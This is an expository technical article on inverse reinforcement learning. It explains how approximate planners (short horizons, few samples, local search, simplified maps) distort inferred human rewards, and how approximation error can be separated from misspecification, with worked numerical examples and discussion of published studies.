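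If an event has a 1 per cent chance of happening, ten samples will miss it about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.99^10 is about 0.90. Suppose a mountain road is better than the valley road by 1, except for a 1 per cent chance of an accident worth −200. On average, the mountain road is then worse by about 1, so a driver who weighs the risk correctly takes the valley road. A driver who decides by imagining ten trips will imagine no accident about nine times out of ten, and so will take the mountain road.

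Suppose the observer's planner draws ten samples, but the driver is careful and always takes the valley road. The planner gives that choice a probability of about 10 per cent. Trying a reward function in which accidents are even worse would not help, because the ten samples contain no accident 90 per cent of the time, whether an accident is worth −2,000 or −20,000. Only a change in the value of an ordinary trip can make the driver's behaviour likely, so the observer concludes that the driver dislikes mountain roads. The observer would then expect the driver to dislike even a mountain road with no risk of accidents, which the driver might enjoy. The planner would need about 300 samples to miss the accident only 5 per cent of the time.

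Small samples can also make a planner overvalue situations that offer a choice. Suppose two gambles each pay 1 or −1 with equal probability, so both are worth 0. A planner samples each gamble once and assumes that the person will take whichever came out better. At least one sample is a win three times out of four, so the planner values the choice at 0.5 on average. Using this planner as a model of a person therefore assumes that the person expects to be lucky whenever they can choose among several gambles.

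The result also depends on when the program draws its samples. If it draws new ones for every trip, it models a driver who forgets about accidents on most days. If it draws ten futures once and reuses them for every trip and every candidate reward function, it has a 90 per cent chance of modelling a driver who believes accidents are impossible.

### Improving a single plan

A car or a robot arm can follow infinitely many paths. Planners for these machines often start with one path and keep making small changes until no small change improves it, without ever comparing it with a very different path.

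In 2012, Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun applied this idea to reward inference. Their method estimates the probability of a demonstrated path from the slope and curvature of the reward around it, so the path only has to be better than its close neighbours. They presented this as an advantage because the program can learn from people who have not found the best path overall. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also works locally, comparing the planner's best path with the demonstration over one short stretch at a time. It then combines the results, because the full problem becomes unmanageable in systems with many dimensions.

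A local planner, which makes small adjustments to one path, describes a person who refines a habit. It suits a commuter who has perfected their braking and lane changes on the road round the north side of a lake but has never tried the southern road, which would be better for them by 4. An observer using this planner can learn from the commuter's braking how they balance speed against comfort, and draws no conclusion from their choice of road. An observer whose planner compares both roads would wrongly conclude that the northern road has something worth at least 4 to this commuter.

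The local planner is less suitable for a commuter who has tried both roads and prefers the north side for its view. Their choice of road is the best evidence of how much the view matters to them, but the local planner leaves that choice out of the likelihood.

The program may also start its search from its own path instead of the demonstrated one. If that path runs south of the lake, small changes will never move it across the water to the northern road. The planner will then predict the southern road for every commuter, including those with a good reason to go north.

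### Expecting the answer to turn up

Sometimes a planner must also represent what the person does not know. Exact planning then takes much more computation, because an action can change the person's beliefs as well as the world. One common shortcut, which robotics researchers call QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next action. For each possible state of the world, it calculates the value of an action to someone who will know the true state from then on. It then averages these values, weighted by the probability the person currently gives each state.

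Suppose someone wants dinner, which is worth 10 to them. There are two restaurants, and one is closed tonight, but they don't know which. They can phone to find out, which is a nuisance worth −1. They can walk to the corner, which is worth −0.5 and gives them no information. Or they can pick a restaurant at random and go without dinner if it is closed.

| First action | Value with exact planning | Value if the answer will turn up anyway |
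|---|---|---|
| Phone | 9 | 9 |
| Walk to the corner | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Pick a restaurant at random | 5 | 5 |

An exact planner predicts that the person will make the phone call, while the shortcut predicts that they will set off for the corner, expecting to know the answer by the time they arrive. The shortcut assigns no value to the information from the call because it assumes the person will learn it without calling.

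If the person does phone, an observer who uses the shortcut will probably conclude that phoning barely bothers them, or even that they enjoy it. The same mistake could affect anything people do to find something out, so someone who visits a flat before renting it might appear to like visiting flats.

The person in this model undervalues gathering information because they expect to learn the truth whatever they do. Evans and colleagues' agent undervalued a look inside a restaurant for the opposite reason. It assumed that it would soon stop learning, so it expected to remain ignorant even if it looked.

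A cruder shortcut picks the most likely state and plans as though it were certain. If the person thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the left-hand restaurant is open, this planner assigns a value of 10 to going straight there and 9 to phoning first. It describes an overconfident person who sees any precaution as wasted effort.

### Leaving things off the map

Removing objects from the planner's map amounts, as noted earlier, to assuming that the person ignores them. Banerjee and colleagues turn this into an exact model, in which a person attends to some of the objects in a scene and plans perfectly as if the others were not there. If C is the set of objects they attend to, and s[C] is the scene with only those objects in it, their policy is

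π_C(a | s) = π*(a | s[C]),

where π* is the optimal policy. A planner with a simplified map computes the same thing.

The person in the model tends to choose a set of objects, C, that leads to good results without being too large. When they overtake on a motorway, they attend to the car in front and the one in the passing lane, but ignore a car parked by the roadside because it doesn't affect what they should do. Experience also affects their attention. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that someone who has driven a lot in North Dakota may learn to look out for ice, while someone from southern California may ignore it. A programmer might choose C less sensibly, for example by removing dangerous objects because they are small or difficult to simulate.

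Banerjee and colleagues' simulated driving world shows how this could affect an inference. The penalty is 1 for driving straight ahead by one or two squares, 2 for moving diagonally, and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car slips sideways 40 per cent of the time. Swerving around an icy square with two diagonal moves adds 3 to the penalty for a two-square move straight ahead. An attentive driver will gladly accept this if there is a parked car next to the ice. If the planner's map has no ice, the swerve seems to add 3 for no benefit, and the observer may conclude that the driver wanted something in the other lane.

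Merging states is usually a milder simplification. The Google Maps researchers merged each road segment that had only one way out into the segment that followed, adding up features such as distance. Drivers have no choice to make on such a segment, so merging it changes nothing if the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

With other reward functions, merging road segments can change the person being modelled. Suppose a driver's dislike of a rough road grows with the square of its roughness. Two segments with a roughness of 1 have a penalty of 1 each, 2 in total, but a merged segment with a roughness of 2 has a penalty of 4. The planner then models someone who dislikes one long rough stretch more than two short ones. The effect was negligible in the Google Maps tests. Together with a lossless change to the busiest junctions, merging made training 2.7 times as fast, and the share of routes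 that the system predicted exactly stayed at about 45 per cent.

### Several shortcuts in one planner

Many programs combine shortcuts, so the person they describe has all the corresponding limitations. MacGlashan and Littman's planner can look a few steps ahead, average over later mistakes and sample the outcomes of each action. One limitation can hide another, so if an accident lies beyond the planner's horizon, drawing more samples will not reveal it. The table treats each shortcut separately.

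| Shortcut | Person it describes | Mistake about someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Short horizon with nothing beyond it | Wanders until a reward comes into range, and may then change course | Explains a walk towards a distant goal by a liking for places on the way |
| Lower discount factor | Is impatient but keeps to their plans | Exaggerates how much a patient person values distant rewards |
| Noise based on the best path | Expects to make no mistakes later | Adds reward to a branch with many routes if the person picks from a list of whole routes |
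| Noise based on every path | Picks from a list of whole routes, or likes to keep options open | Adds reward to a branch with few routes if the person compares only the best ones |
| Noise averaged over later choices | Foresees their own mistakes and avoids places where they could go wrong | Adds reward to a risky junction if the person does not expect to make mistakes |
| Wrong noise coefficient | Is steadier or more erratic than the real person | Rescales all the rewards, or distorts the unknown ones if some are fixed |
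| Few sampled futures | Overlooks rare events | Explains caution about a rare disaster by a dislike of the activity itself |
| Small changes to a single path | Refines a habit without considering very different options | Ignores what a choice between very different routes reveals |
| Uncertainty that disappears after one step | Expects to find out without trying | Explains a search for information by enjoyment of the search |
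| Objects missing from the map | Never notices those objects | Explains the avoidance of a missing hazard by a liking for the alternative |

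## How the inferred goal absorbs the planner's limits

In several of these mistakes, a person does something because of what it leads to, and the observer concludes that they like doing it. A walker seems to enjoy the squares on the way to a distant goal, and someone who phones a restaurant seems to enjoy phoning. If the observer's planner does not look far enough ahead to reach an action's results, the observer can explain the action only by a reward for the action itself.

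Whether this happens depends on which reward functions the observer considers. At the fork, the observer with the two-step planner was choosing between two values for the meal and learned nothing from the person's turns. If the observer can instead give a reward to any action in any state, a short-sighted planner can fit the person's turns perfectly, but with the wrong reward.

### A planner that looks one step ahead

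The algebra is simplest for a horizon of one step. The person is far-sighted and Boltzmann-rational with α = 1, so they choose each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a), where Q counts everything that follows. The planner counts only an immediate reward r, so it predicts each action with probability proportional to exp r(s, a). With enough observations, the observer finds a reward that makes the two agree:

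exp r(s, a) / Σ exp r(s, b) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b).

The sums cancel when the observer compares two actions in the same state, so the difference in r between the two actions must equal the difference in Q. This holds for every pair of actions, which means that

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c(s),

where c(s) can be any number, as long as it is the same for every action in the state. The program was meant to estimate immediate reward, but it has estimated long-run value.

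If the meal at the fork is worth 5, Q is 2 for the left turn and 5 for the right turn. An observer who knows that the snack is worth 2 must set c to zero there, and so gives the right turn a reward of 5. This assigns the meal's whole value to the first step towards it, so the program has recorded a means as an end. The planner predicts a right turn with probability 0.95, which is exactly how often the person turns right, so watching more turns would not reveal the mistake.

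### The fitted reward as a shaped reward

The observations do not determine c(s), but one choice has a useful property. Write R for the true reward and V(s) for the value of a state. Since Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where E is the average over possible next states, setting c(s) to −V(s) gives

r(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] − V(s).

The fitted reward is the true reward plus a bonus for moving to a better state. Programmers use such bonuses to speed up a machine's learning by rewarding progress towards a goal, a technique called reward shaping. The programmer chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this never changes which policy is best. In the fitted reward, the potential function is V.

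The proof works because the potential of each intermediate state along a path is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the potentials at the two ends. The potential at the start is the same for every route, and the potential at the end is zero if nothing follows it. At the fork, the shaped reward is −3 for turning left and 0 for turning right, and it is 0 for every later step down the corridor, including the one that reaches the meal. The totals are therefore −3 and 0, which differ by 3, just as the true values of 2 and 5 do. In this environment, even a planner that looks all the way to the meal would make the right predictions with the shaped reward.

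### After the restaurant closes

Suppose the corridor is a street and the meal is in a restaurant at the far end. The restaurant closes, and both the person and the assistant that learned from them have this information. The person can now get a reward of 2 by turning left for the snack and nothing by turning right, so they turn left with probability 0.88. The assistant's learned reward still values the right turn 3 more than the left, so it predicts a left turn with probability 0.05. If it were guiding the person, it would lead them away from the snack and toward the closed restaurant.

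Giving the assistant a planner that looks further ahead would not help. The new planner can predict that there will be no meal, but the learned reward assigns no value to the meal itself. The planner adds up the zeros along the street and compares the total with −3, so the assistant still turns right.

This does not contradict the theorem, which holds for any potential function, even one based on out-of-date values. A shaping bonus depends on the state the person actually reaches. Before the restaurant closed, standing outside it had a value of 5. Someone who now finds the door locked moves to a state worth nothing, so their bonus is −5. A far-sighted planner that counted this loss would compare −5 on the right with −3 on the left and correctly turn left. But the fitted reward is attached to the action of walking on, and it includes the value of the place that action used to lead to. Nobody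 in the data ever arrived at a locked door, so the program could not have learned about the loss from the observations.

Observing people in several environments is a standard remedy for ambiguity about their rewards. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains that demonstrations in one environment leave parts of the reward undetermined, partly because of potential shaping, and that two sufficiently different environments can settle them. But its main results assume that the expert plans as modeled. If the modeled planner is weaker than the person, the second environment produces conflicting evidence about the reward instead of settling it.

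Suppose the observer watches the person on equal numbers of days when the restaurant is open and closed. With a one-step planner, the observer can match the person's choices only if the reward for turning right is 3 higher than for turning left on open days and 2 lower on closed days. If the reward cannot depend on whether the restaurant is open, the best fit predicts a right turn with probability 0.54 every day, which is poor enough for the observer to notice that something is wrong. If the reward can depend on whether the restaurant is open, the planner fits both kinds of day perfectly, and the error stays hidden until something else changes.

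### Why a stronger planner can make things worse

Programmers have a good reason to use a weak planner for learning and a strong one afterwards. Learning may require thousands of plans, whereas an assistant that already has a reward function needs only one plan before it acts, so it can look much further ahead.

Even if nothing in the environment changes, this switch is safe only for some choices of c(s), and fitting with the one-step planner does not favor those choices. The program's choice differs from the safe one by d(s) = c(s) + V(s), so the fitted reward is the shaped reward plus d(s). The one-step planner is unaffected by d(s) because it is the same for every action in the state. A planner that looks further ahead adds up d(s) over all the states it expects to pass through, which may change the route it chooses.

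For example, suppose the meal is worth 1, so the person prefers the snack, and the program sets c(s) to zero everywhere. Turning left gets a reward of 2. Turning right gets a reward of 1, and so does each of the three steps that follow, because each also leads to the meal. The one-step planner compares 2 with 1 and correctly predicts a left turn with probability 0.73. A better planner that looks four steps ahead counts the meal four times, so it compares 2 with 4. It predicts a left turn with probability 0.12 and would send the person to the meal, which they like less.

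A lane leading from the street back to the fork would make this worse, since a strong planner could collect the same rewards on every lap. Without discounting, potential-based bonuses prevent this because they sum to zero around a loop. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known bugs in reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that any change other than adding a potential-based bonus or rescaling the reward may lead to a worse policy in some environment. More changes are harmless in a single known environment, and *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the changes that preserve the best policies in that environment.

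Absorption isn't limited to a horizon of one step. Kim and colleagues show that over a window of h steps, the shaping bonuses add up to

γ^h Φ(s_h) − Φ(s_0),

where s_0 is the first state in the window and s_h is the state reached at the end. If Φ is the true value function, the first term replaces everything that an h-step planner leaves out. The planner then predicts the same choices as one with a full horizon.

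Kim and colleagues wanted to keep this long-run value out of the reward. Their planners have different horizons but share one reward function. The planners already estimate the long-run value separately, so the shared reward has no shaping term. A flexible enough reward function could still reproduce that term, so removing it makes absorption less likely but does not rule it out.

### Rewards designed for limited agents

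Designers of artificial agents sometimes create this mismatch on purpose. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) asked whether an agent with limited computing power should have the same reward function as its designer. They simulated a bird on a nine-square grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm appeared at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, a new one appeared at the end of another. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible.

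In the first experiment, the bird planned between 0 and 9 steps ahead, and finding the worm sometimes required looking 8 steps ahead. A bird with a shorter horizon often saw no reward within range and moved at random. Sorg and colleagues gave it a second reward for actions it had not taken recently in its current state, and tuned the weights of the two rewards separately for each horizon. At intermediate horizons, the bird ate many more worms with the tuned reward. In some cases, the tuned reward helped at least as much as letting the bird plan two steps further ahead. At 8 steps or more, tuning did not help because the designer's reward already produced the best behaviour.

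In a second experiment, the bird could plan far ahead but couldn't see a worm until it was on the same square. With the designer's reward, it ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, while a bird moving at random ate one every 167 steps. With the tuned reward, it ate one every 13 steps. The tuned weights were 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for trying something it had not done recently. Someone who mistook these for the designer's goals would think the designer cared nearly seven times as much about variety as about worms.

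Sorg and colleagues did not test a tuned reward with a stronger planner, but these weights suggest what would happen. Suppose a bird with perfect sight and foresight repeats a tour of ten different moves and eats one worm on each tour. The worms earn it about 0.015 per step. Doubling the tour to twenty different moves would add about 0.05 per step to its reward for variety, so the bird would gain by taking the longer tour even if it then ate no worms.

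Reward inference with a weak planner resembles this kind of tuning, except that it adjusts the reward until the planner imitates the person. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* defines the best internal reward for a specific agent and environment. An inferred reward may likewise depend on the planner used to infer it, although its user usually treats it as a fact about the person alone.

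Tuned rewards can sometimes work in a new environment. In another experiment, Sorg and colleagues tuned rewards for an agent whose model of the world was wrong in one place, which was a dark room in one environment and a square with a strong fan in another. In the windy environment, the agent earned 0.078 worms per step with the reward tuned for the dark room, 0.081 with a reward tuned for the windy environment, and 0.034 with the designer's reward. The tuned rewards encouraged the agent to avoid places it could not predict and to try unfamiliar actions, which was useful in both environments. The agent also had the same limits in both. A reward for walking down one particular street is much less likely to remain useful in a new environment.

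A result from statistics supports planning with the same planner that was used to infer the reward. *Estimating the “Wrong” Graphical Model* (Wainwright, 2006) studies programs that fit a statistical model to data and then use it to predict the clean version of a new, noisy observation. The models, called Markov random fields, describe how many connected quantities, such as the pixels of an image, vary together. Both steps usually take too much computation to do exactly. Wainwright proved that when the prediction has to be approximate, using the same approximation to fit the model can improve the result. The fitted model is wrong even with unlimited data, but its errors partly compensate for those in prediction.

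This is only an analogy for planning, and Wainwright's new observations come from the same source as the program's training data. His result therefore gives no reason to expect the errors to offset each other after the restaurant closes. Keeping the weak planner also defeats much of the purpose of inferring a reward. At the fork, the assistant would copy the person's choices, and the programmer could have built it to do that without inferring a goal.

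### Behaviour that a fitted reward does not reproduce

An unrestricted reward function can completely hide a planner's errors. Suppose a person's choices depend only on the current state, and they have some chance of taking every action. Setting r(s, a) = log P(a | s) makes the one-step planner reproduce their behaviour exactly. The same reward also works for a full-horizon every-path planner, because every state's value is then log Σ P(a | s) = log 1 = 0, and looking ahead makes no difference. A good fit in one environment is therefore weak evidence that either planner describes the person.

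In practice, programs usually restrict the reward function, and this limits what it can absorb. Banerjee and colleagues provide an example in their simulated driving world, where a car earns 100 for reaching its goal and loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone. The probability that a simulated driver attends to a given set of objects, C, and ignores the rest is proportional to

exp(V(C) − |C| + bias(C)),

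where V(C) is how well the resulting drive goes on average in the real scene, and |C| is the number of objects in the set. The bias makes some kinds of object more or less likely to attract attention. In the test, each ice patch that the driver could see lowered the exponent by 10 if it was in the set, each cone raised it by 10, and parked cars had no bias.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 drives in a single scenario and fitted standard inverse reinforcement learning to them. They gave the method the true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on any ice patch and another for ice between cones. They also let it fit the discount factor, the Boltzmann noise coefficient, and the probability of choosing an action completely at random. If a liking for ice could explain the inattentive driver's behavior, these settings gave the method a good chance of finding that explanation.

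The fit was poor. The original drivers visited two ice patches between the cones about equally often, but drivers simulated from the fitted model visited the first and mostly avoided the second. The simulated drivers also drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. Banerjee and colleagues compared three increasingly flexible versions of the method, and even the most flexible captured the behaviour only to a limited extent.

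One likely reason is that a bonus changes how much the driver values ice, but not what they expect to happen on it. An inattentive driver crosses the ice because they don't expect to slip. The fitted driver knows about the danger, so the bonus has to outweigh it, and a bonus that is more than enough for one patch may be too small for another.

Another limit would remain even with a separate reward for every action in every state. The simulated drivers choose what to attend to once, at the start of each drive. Suppose half ignore all ice and half notice it, and the road has two easily avoided icy patches, one after the other. Half the drivers then cross both patches and half avoid both. A model in which choices depend only on the current position can match the 50 per cent crossing rate at each patch, but it predicts that half the drivers will cross exactly one patch, which none of them do.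 To fix this, the modeller would have to include the driver's earlier choices, or their attention, in the state.

The driving result shows that this failure can occur, but doesn't estimate how often. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scenario in which fitted rewards would fall short, and they claim only that standard methods "are not guaranteed" to recover this behaviour. They simulated all the drivers, and the attention-based model they used for comparison had the same form as the model that produced the data. A richer set of rewards might have fitted this scenario better, but more of the driver's inattention could then have been mistaken for preferences.

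The rest of the study instead estimates the drivers' attention and treats their rewards as known. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers with different biases, each making 125 drives across 25 scenarios. Their method recovered biases about ice and cones well but was less accurate for biases about parked cars. A driver who ignores a parked car can lose 100 for the crash and another 100 for missing the goal, while the biases ranged only from −50 to 50. Even a strong bias therefore had little effect on whether a driver attended to a car that was in the way.

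They also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of real driving records, using about 12 minutes of driving for each. Software controlled these drivers, while the other vehicles followed recorded human routes. Since the method takes the rewards as given, it could make the reverse mistake with real people and infer that someone who enjoys driving on ice has failed to notice the ice.

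## When approximation error and misspecification are the same error

When a program infers the wrong goal, the fault may lie in the planner's shortcut or in the theory of behaviour that the planner was meant to follow. For example, the planner may have stopped calculating too early, or the theory may have included a false assumption about what a person knew. These are the same error in terms of their effect on the inferred goal, but they are reduced in different ways, so a modeller has to tell them apart to decide what to fix.

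### Three policies at the fork

The person, the declared model and the implemented planner each have a policy. If P, D and I are the probabilities that these three policies give to the same action, then

P − I = (P − D) + (D − I).

The total error, P − I, is the sum of the misspecification, P − D, and the approximation error, D − I. Either part can be positive or negative, so they can cancel.

Suppose the meal at the fork is worth 5, and the modeller specifies that the person is far-sighted. Such a person would turn left for the snack with probability 0.05. To save time, the modeller runs the two-step planner instead, which turns left with probability 0.88. The table shows the errors for this and some other combinations.

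| Person | Declared model | Planner that runs | Misspecification | Approximation error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Two-step | 0.83 | −0.83 | 0 |
| Far-sighted | Far-sighted | Two-step | 0 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Short-sighted | Far-sighted | Exact | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Far-sighted | Two-step | Two-step | −0.83 | 0 | −0.83 |
| Short-sighted | Two-step | Two-step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

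In the top row, the modeller's theory is wrong and the code computes it badly, yet the program predicts the person perfectly. In the row below, the theory is right, but the same code's prediction is off by 0.83.

The posterior doesn't depend on the declared model at all. Over many visits to the fork, the average log-likelihood of a candidate reward function R (the logarithm of the probability that the program gives to each turn) approaches

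Σ P(a) log I_R(a),

where the sum runs over the two turns and I_R is the implemented planner's policy under R. This quantity and the prior settle every comparison between candidates. It contains the person's policy and the planner's, but not D.

Which model the modeller declares changes only what people call the error. Suppose the two-step planner is wrong by 0.83 about a far-sighted person. A reviewer would call this a numerical error if the modeller had declared a far-sighted model, and a false theory of the person if the modeller had declared a two-step model.

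The errors also depend on the reward, which is unknown. If the meal is worth 1, the far-sighted model predicts a left turn with probability 0.73, and the approximation error is only −0.15. A programmer who tested the shortcut only on low-reward meals would think it fairly harmless.

### What the modeller declared

Some modellers explicitly make the limited algorithm their model of the person. Jacob and colleagues, for example, define a person's policy as the output of a search that stops early. If the code runs that same search, the approximation error is zero apart from bugs and rounding, and any remaining gap between the program and the person is misspecification. The modeller therefore cannot blame a poor prediction on limited computing power.

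A programmer may install a planner, set its horizon to whatever runs overnight, and never declare a model of how people behave. The total error, which is the difference between the person's policy and the planner's, still exists, but there is no fact about how much of it is approximation error and how much is misspecification. The programmer could declare a model afterwards and choose a convenient one. The horizon is a computational approximation if people are assumed to plan perfectly, but a claim about psychology if they are assumed to look two steps ahead. Neither choice changes the inferred goal. For the same reason, approximation errors from two studies can be compared only if the same model was declared in both.

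Theoretical work on misspecification often leaves out the middle policy. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) compare only the algorithm's assumed model and the person's real behaviour, as in their earlier paper. Their results also cover approximation error if the assumed model is the planner that the code runs, but if it is the declared model, they do not apply to a program that runs something else.

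The declaration does matter when choosing how to reduce the error. More computation brings the implemented planner closer to the declared model, and better psychology brings the declared model closer to the person. In the top row of the table, more computation alone would raise the total error from 0 to 0.83. If the approximation error is known to be below 0.01, the total error is within 0.01 of the misspecification, so a faster computer won't help much.

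### How errors in value add up

A modeller who trusts the declared model needs to know how accurate the planner must be. Suppose the planner's value for every action is within e of the value under the declared model. In the Boltzmann formula, the numerator exp(αQ) is then wrong by a factor of at most exp(αe), and so is the sum in the denominator. In the worst case, one is too high and the other too low, so

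exp(−2αe) ≤ I(a | s) / D(a | s) ≤ exp(2αe).

The likelihood multiplies one such probability for each observed action, so after n actions it may be wrong by a factor of exp(2αne). The posterior odds between two candidates may be wrong by a factor of exp(4αne), because the likelihood may be too high under one and too low under the other. With α = 1 and e = 0.1, the second factor is 1.5 after one action, 55 after ten and about 2 × 10^17 after a hundred.

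At the fork, the two-step planner undervalues the right turn by 5 and values the left turn correctly. Adding 2.5 to both values doesn't change the probabilities, but it makes each value wrong by 2.5, so e = 2.5 and the bound for a single turn is exp(5), or 148. The planner's probability of a left turn is 18.6 times too high, and its probability of a right turn is 8.0 times too low. The product of these two factors is 148.

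The errors reach their worst case over many actions only if they are all in the same direction. Errors that vary at random from one action to the next partly cancel. Errors from a short planning horizon cancel less, because the planner undervalues the same turn in the same way on every visit.

Evidence accumulates too. If a far-sighted person values the meal at 5, each turn adds on average 1.08 to the log-odds in favour of 5 over 1. Planner error can subtract at most 4αe per turn, so with α = 1 the log-odds will favour the right value in the long run if e is below 0.27. If the alternative to 5 is 4.9 instead of 1, each turn adds only about 0.0002, and the same guarantee requires e to be below 0.00006.

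Longer records therefore require more accurate planners to keep the posterior close to the declared model's. To keep the odds within a factor of 2 over 1,000 choices, e must be at most 0.00017, and doubling the number of choices halves that limit. The extra computation depends on the planner. Value iteration with a discount factor of 0.95 needs at most 14 more passes to halve the error. A planner that averages over sampled futures typically needs four times as many samples, because its error shrinks with the square root of their number.

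### Small errors in behaviour, large errors in reward

The bound limits how far the planner's choices can differ from the declared model's, but not the error in the inferred reward, even when the declared model is nearly right. Suppose one person values the left turn 0.01 more than the right, and another values it 0.01 less. With α = 1, the first turns left with probability 0.5025 and the second with probability 0.4975. A planner whose probabilities are off by half a percentage point could therefore lead us to infer the opposite of what a person prefers.

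Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. Their theorem covers every continuous model of behaviour, including the Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models. For any such model, a difference between the person's policy and the model's, however small, can leave the distance between the inferred and true reward functions arbitrarily close to 1.

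This result concerns guarantees over a very wide set of reward functions, including those of people who barely care which action they take. The observer at the fork considers only two quite different values for the meal, so a small error in the probabilities matters little there. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still contains the true one.

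Another of their theorems applies to a common shortcut. If the assumed discount factor differs at all from the person's, the usual models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions in any environment where actions make a difference. At that distance, the two functions are nearly unrelated.

Reward shaping helps to explain why such a tiny difference can matter. Suppose the person's discount factor is 0.99 and the planner's is 0.98. Adding the bonus 0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward changes none of the planner's predictions, so the program cannot rule it out. But

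0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless to someone who discounts at 0.99. The last term is an ordinary penalty for reaching certain states. If Φ is 1,000 in some state, the penalty there is 10, and fitting the behaviour puts no upper limit on Φ.

### Raising the compute budget

A modeller who fits one planner to data from one setting cannot tell how much of the total error is approximation error and how much is misspecification, because the posterior does not depend on the declared model. To separate the two, the modeller has to change something that affects one policy but not another. The compute budget is the obvious candidate, since changing it alters the implemented planner's policy but not the person's.

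Suppose an observer has recorded 100 turns at the fork and assumes the meal is worth either 1 or 5. A far-sighted person who values the meal at 5 will turn left about 5 times. If the observer replaces the two-step planner with the exact one, this record becomes about 10^79 times as probable under the best-fitting value. A short-sighted person will turn left about 88 times, and the same change makes that record about 760 times less probable, even under the best-fitting value.

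Computation removes an error in both cases. The fit improves in the first but gets worse in the second, because there the error was cancelling another.

If the meal may have any value, the modeller can no longer tell from the fit that the person is short-sighted. The exact planner can explain 88 left turns by a meal worth nothing, and it fits as well as the two-step planner. But the inferred reward changes from complete uncertainty about the meal to confidence that it is worthless, so the modeller has to track both the fit and the reward as the budget grows.

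| Fit to behaviour | Inferred reward | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Changes, then settles | The shortcut was adding error |
| Gets worse | Changes | The shortcut described the person better than the declared model does |
| Stays the same | Changes | The reward is absorbing the change in the planner |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The approximation error is harmless here, or both budgets miss the same thing |

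In the last row, a planner that looks three steps ahead gives exactly the same results at the fork as one that looks two steps ahead, because the meal is four steps away. A modeller who stopped there would wrongly conclude that the horizon didn't matter.

A model with a longer planning horizon may fit worse because the person is short-sighted. But short horizons can also limit overfitting, so the longer one may predict new behaviour less well even if the person is far-sighted.

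Some planners, such as Kim and colleagues', estimate the value beyond their horizon. They need a different test, because with a perfect estimate the horizon would make no difference on average. In practice, the program learns the estimate from a limited number of simulated runs, and the horizon determines how much the planner relies on the rewards in those runs rather than on the estimate. A better fit at a particular horizon could therefore reflect the quality of the estimate as well as how far ahead the person looks.

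### Changing the clock, the machine or the person

A planner's horizon is a number of steps, and the programmer decides how long a step lasts. If the programmer halves the step length and keeps the same number of steps, the plan covers half as much time. The person's foresight doesn't depend on the step length, so a horizon meant to describe it would need twice as many steps.

In Kim and colleagues' highway task, a step lasts 0.2 seconds, so their horizons of 12 to 24 steps cover 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. Steps of 0.1 seconds would halve those times. A modeller could refit the data with the shorter step, then double the number of steps in the horizon and fit again. If the inferred reward changes in the first refit and changes back in the second, it depends on how many seconds the planner looks ahead, and the modeller needs evidence about how far ahead people plan to choose that number.

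Other settings also depend on the step length. When the step is half as long, a discount factor of 0.99 per step has to become about 0.995, and a reward paid on every step has to be halved. Noise is harder to adjust for, because an action that lasts half as long makes roughly half the difference to what follows, so a Boltzmann-rational person with the same α chooses more randomly at each step. Running the exact planner with both step lengths provides a check, since any change in its results must come from something other than the horizon.

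Kim and colleagues' other task, in which people cross a road, shows that a horizon counted in steps may not cover a fixed amount of time, even within a single task. Standing still takes 100 milliseconds and each movement takes 400, so ten steps cover one second for someone who waits and four seconds for someone who keeps walking. Kim and colleagues chose the horizons to match the layout of the road and point out that they don't correspond to a fixed time. If the planner is read literally as a theory of how many seconds ahead people look, it implies that they look less far ahead when they stop to wait for a car.

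Some planners stop after a fixed time instead of a fixed number of steps. If the modeller reruns the same code on the same data with a faster machine, any change in the inferred reward beyond the usual variation between runs must come from the implemented planner, because the person's actions and the declared model have not changed. A busy server could also change the result. Limiting the planner to a fixed number of calculations would make it repeatable, but the limit would still be an assumption about the person.

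An experimenter can also change the person's conditions instead of the code. Kim and colleagues call their system's inferred depth a "model-derived proxy" for foresight, and they suggest testing it by putting participants under time pressure, which earlier research has linked to shallower planning. If the inferred depth measures foresight, it should fall when people have to hurry. If it stays the same even though other evidence shows people planning less far ahead, it probably reflects something about the planner.

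In simulation, the modeller can separate the errors because they know how the simulated person chooses. Shah and colleagues did this by using the same neural network whether they learned a person's bias from data or assumed one, so only the model of behaviour changed. In a separate test, they replaced the network with an exact planner to measure the loss from approximation. Nobody can do all of this with real people unless they already know what those people want.

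### Discrepancy terms and calibrated models

Engineers who simulate bridges or aircraft draw a similar distinction. They verify a program by checking that it solves its equations correctly, and validate it by checking that the equations describe the real object. Approximation error is a failure of verification, and misspecification is a failure of validation. If an engineer skips verification, a coarse calculation may hide a fault in the equations, and the results will stop matching reality when someone refines the calculation.

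The parallel has a limit. In reward inference, the coarse calculation can describe a person better than the refined one, because a person has to work out what to do and may stop early. A bridge doesn't solve equations to decide how far to bend, so its engineer has no reason to prefer the coarse calculation.

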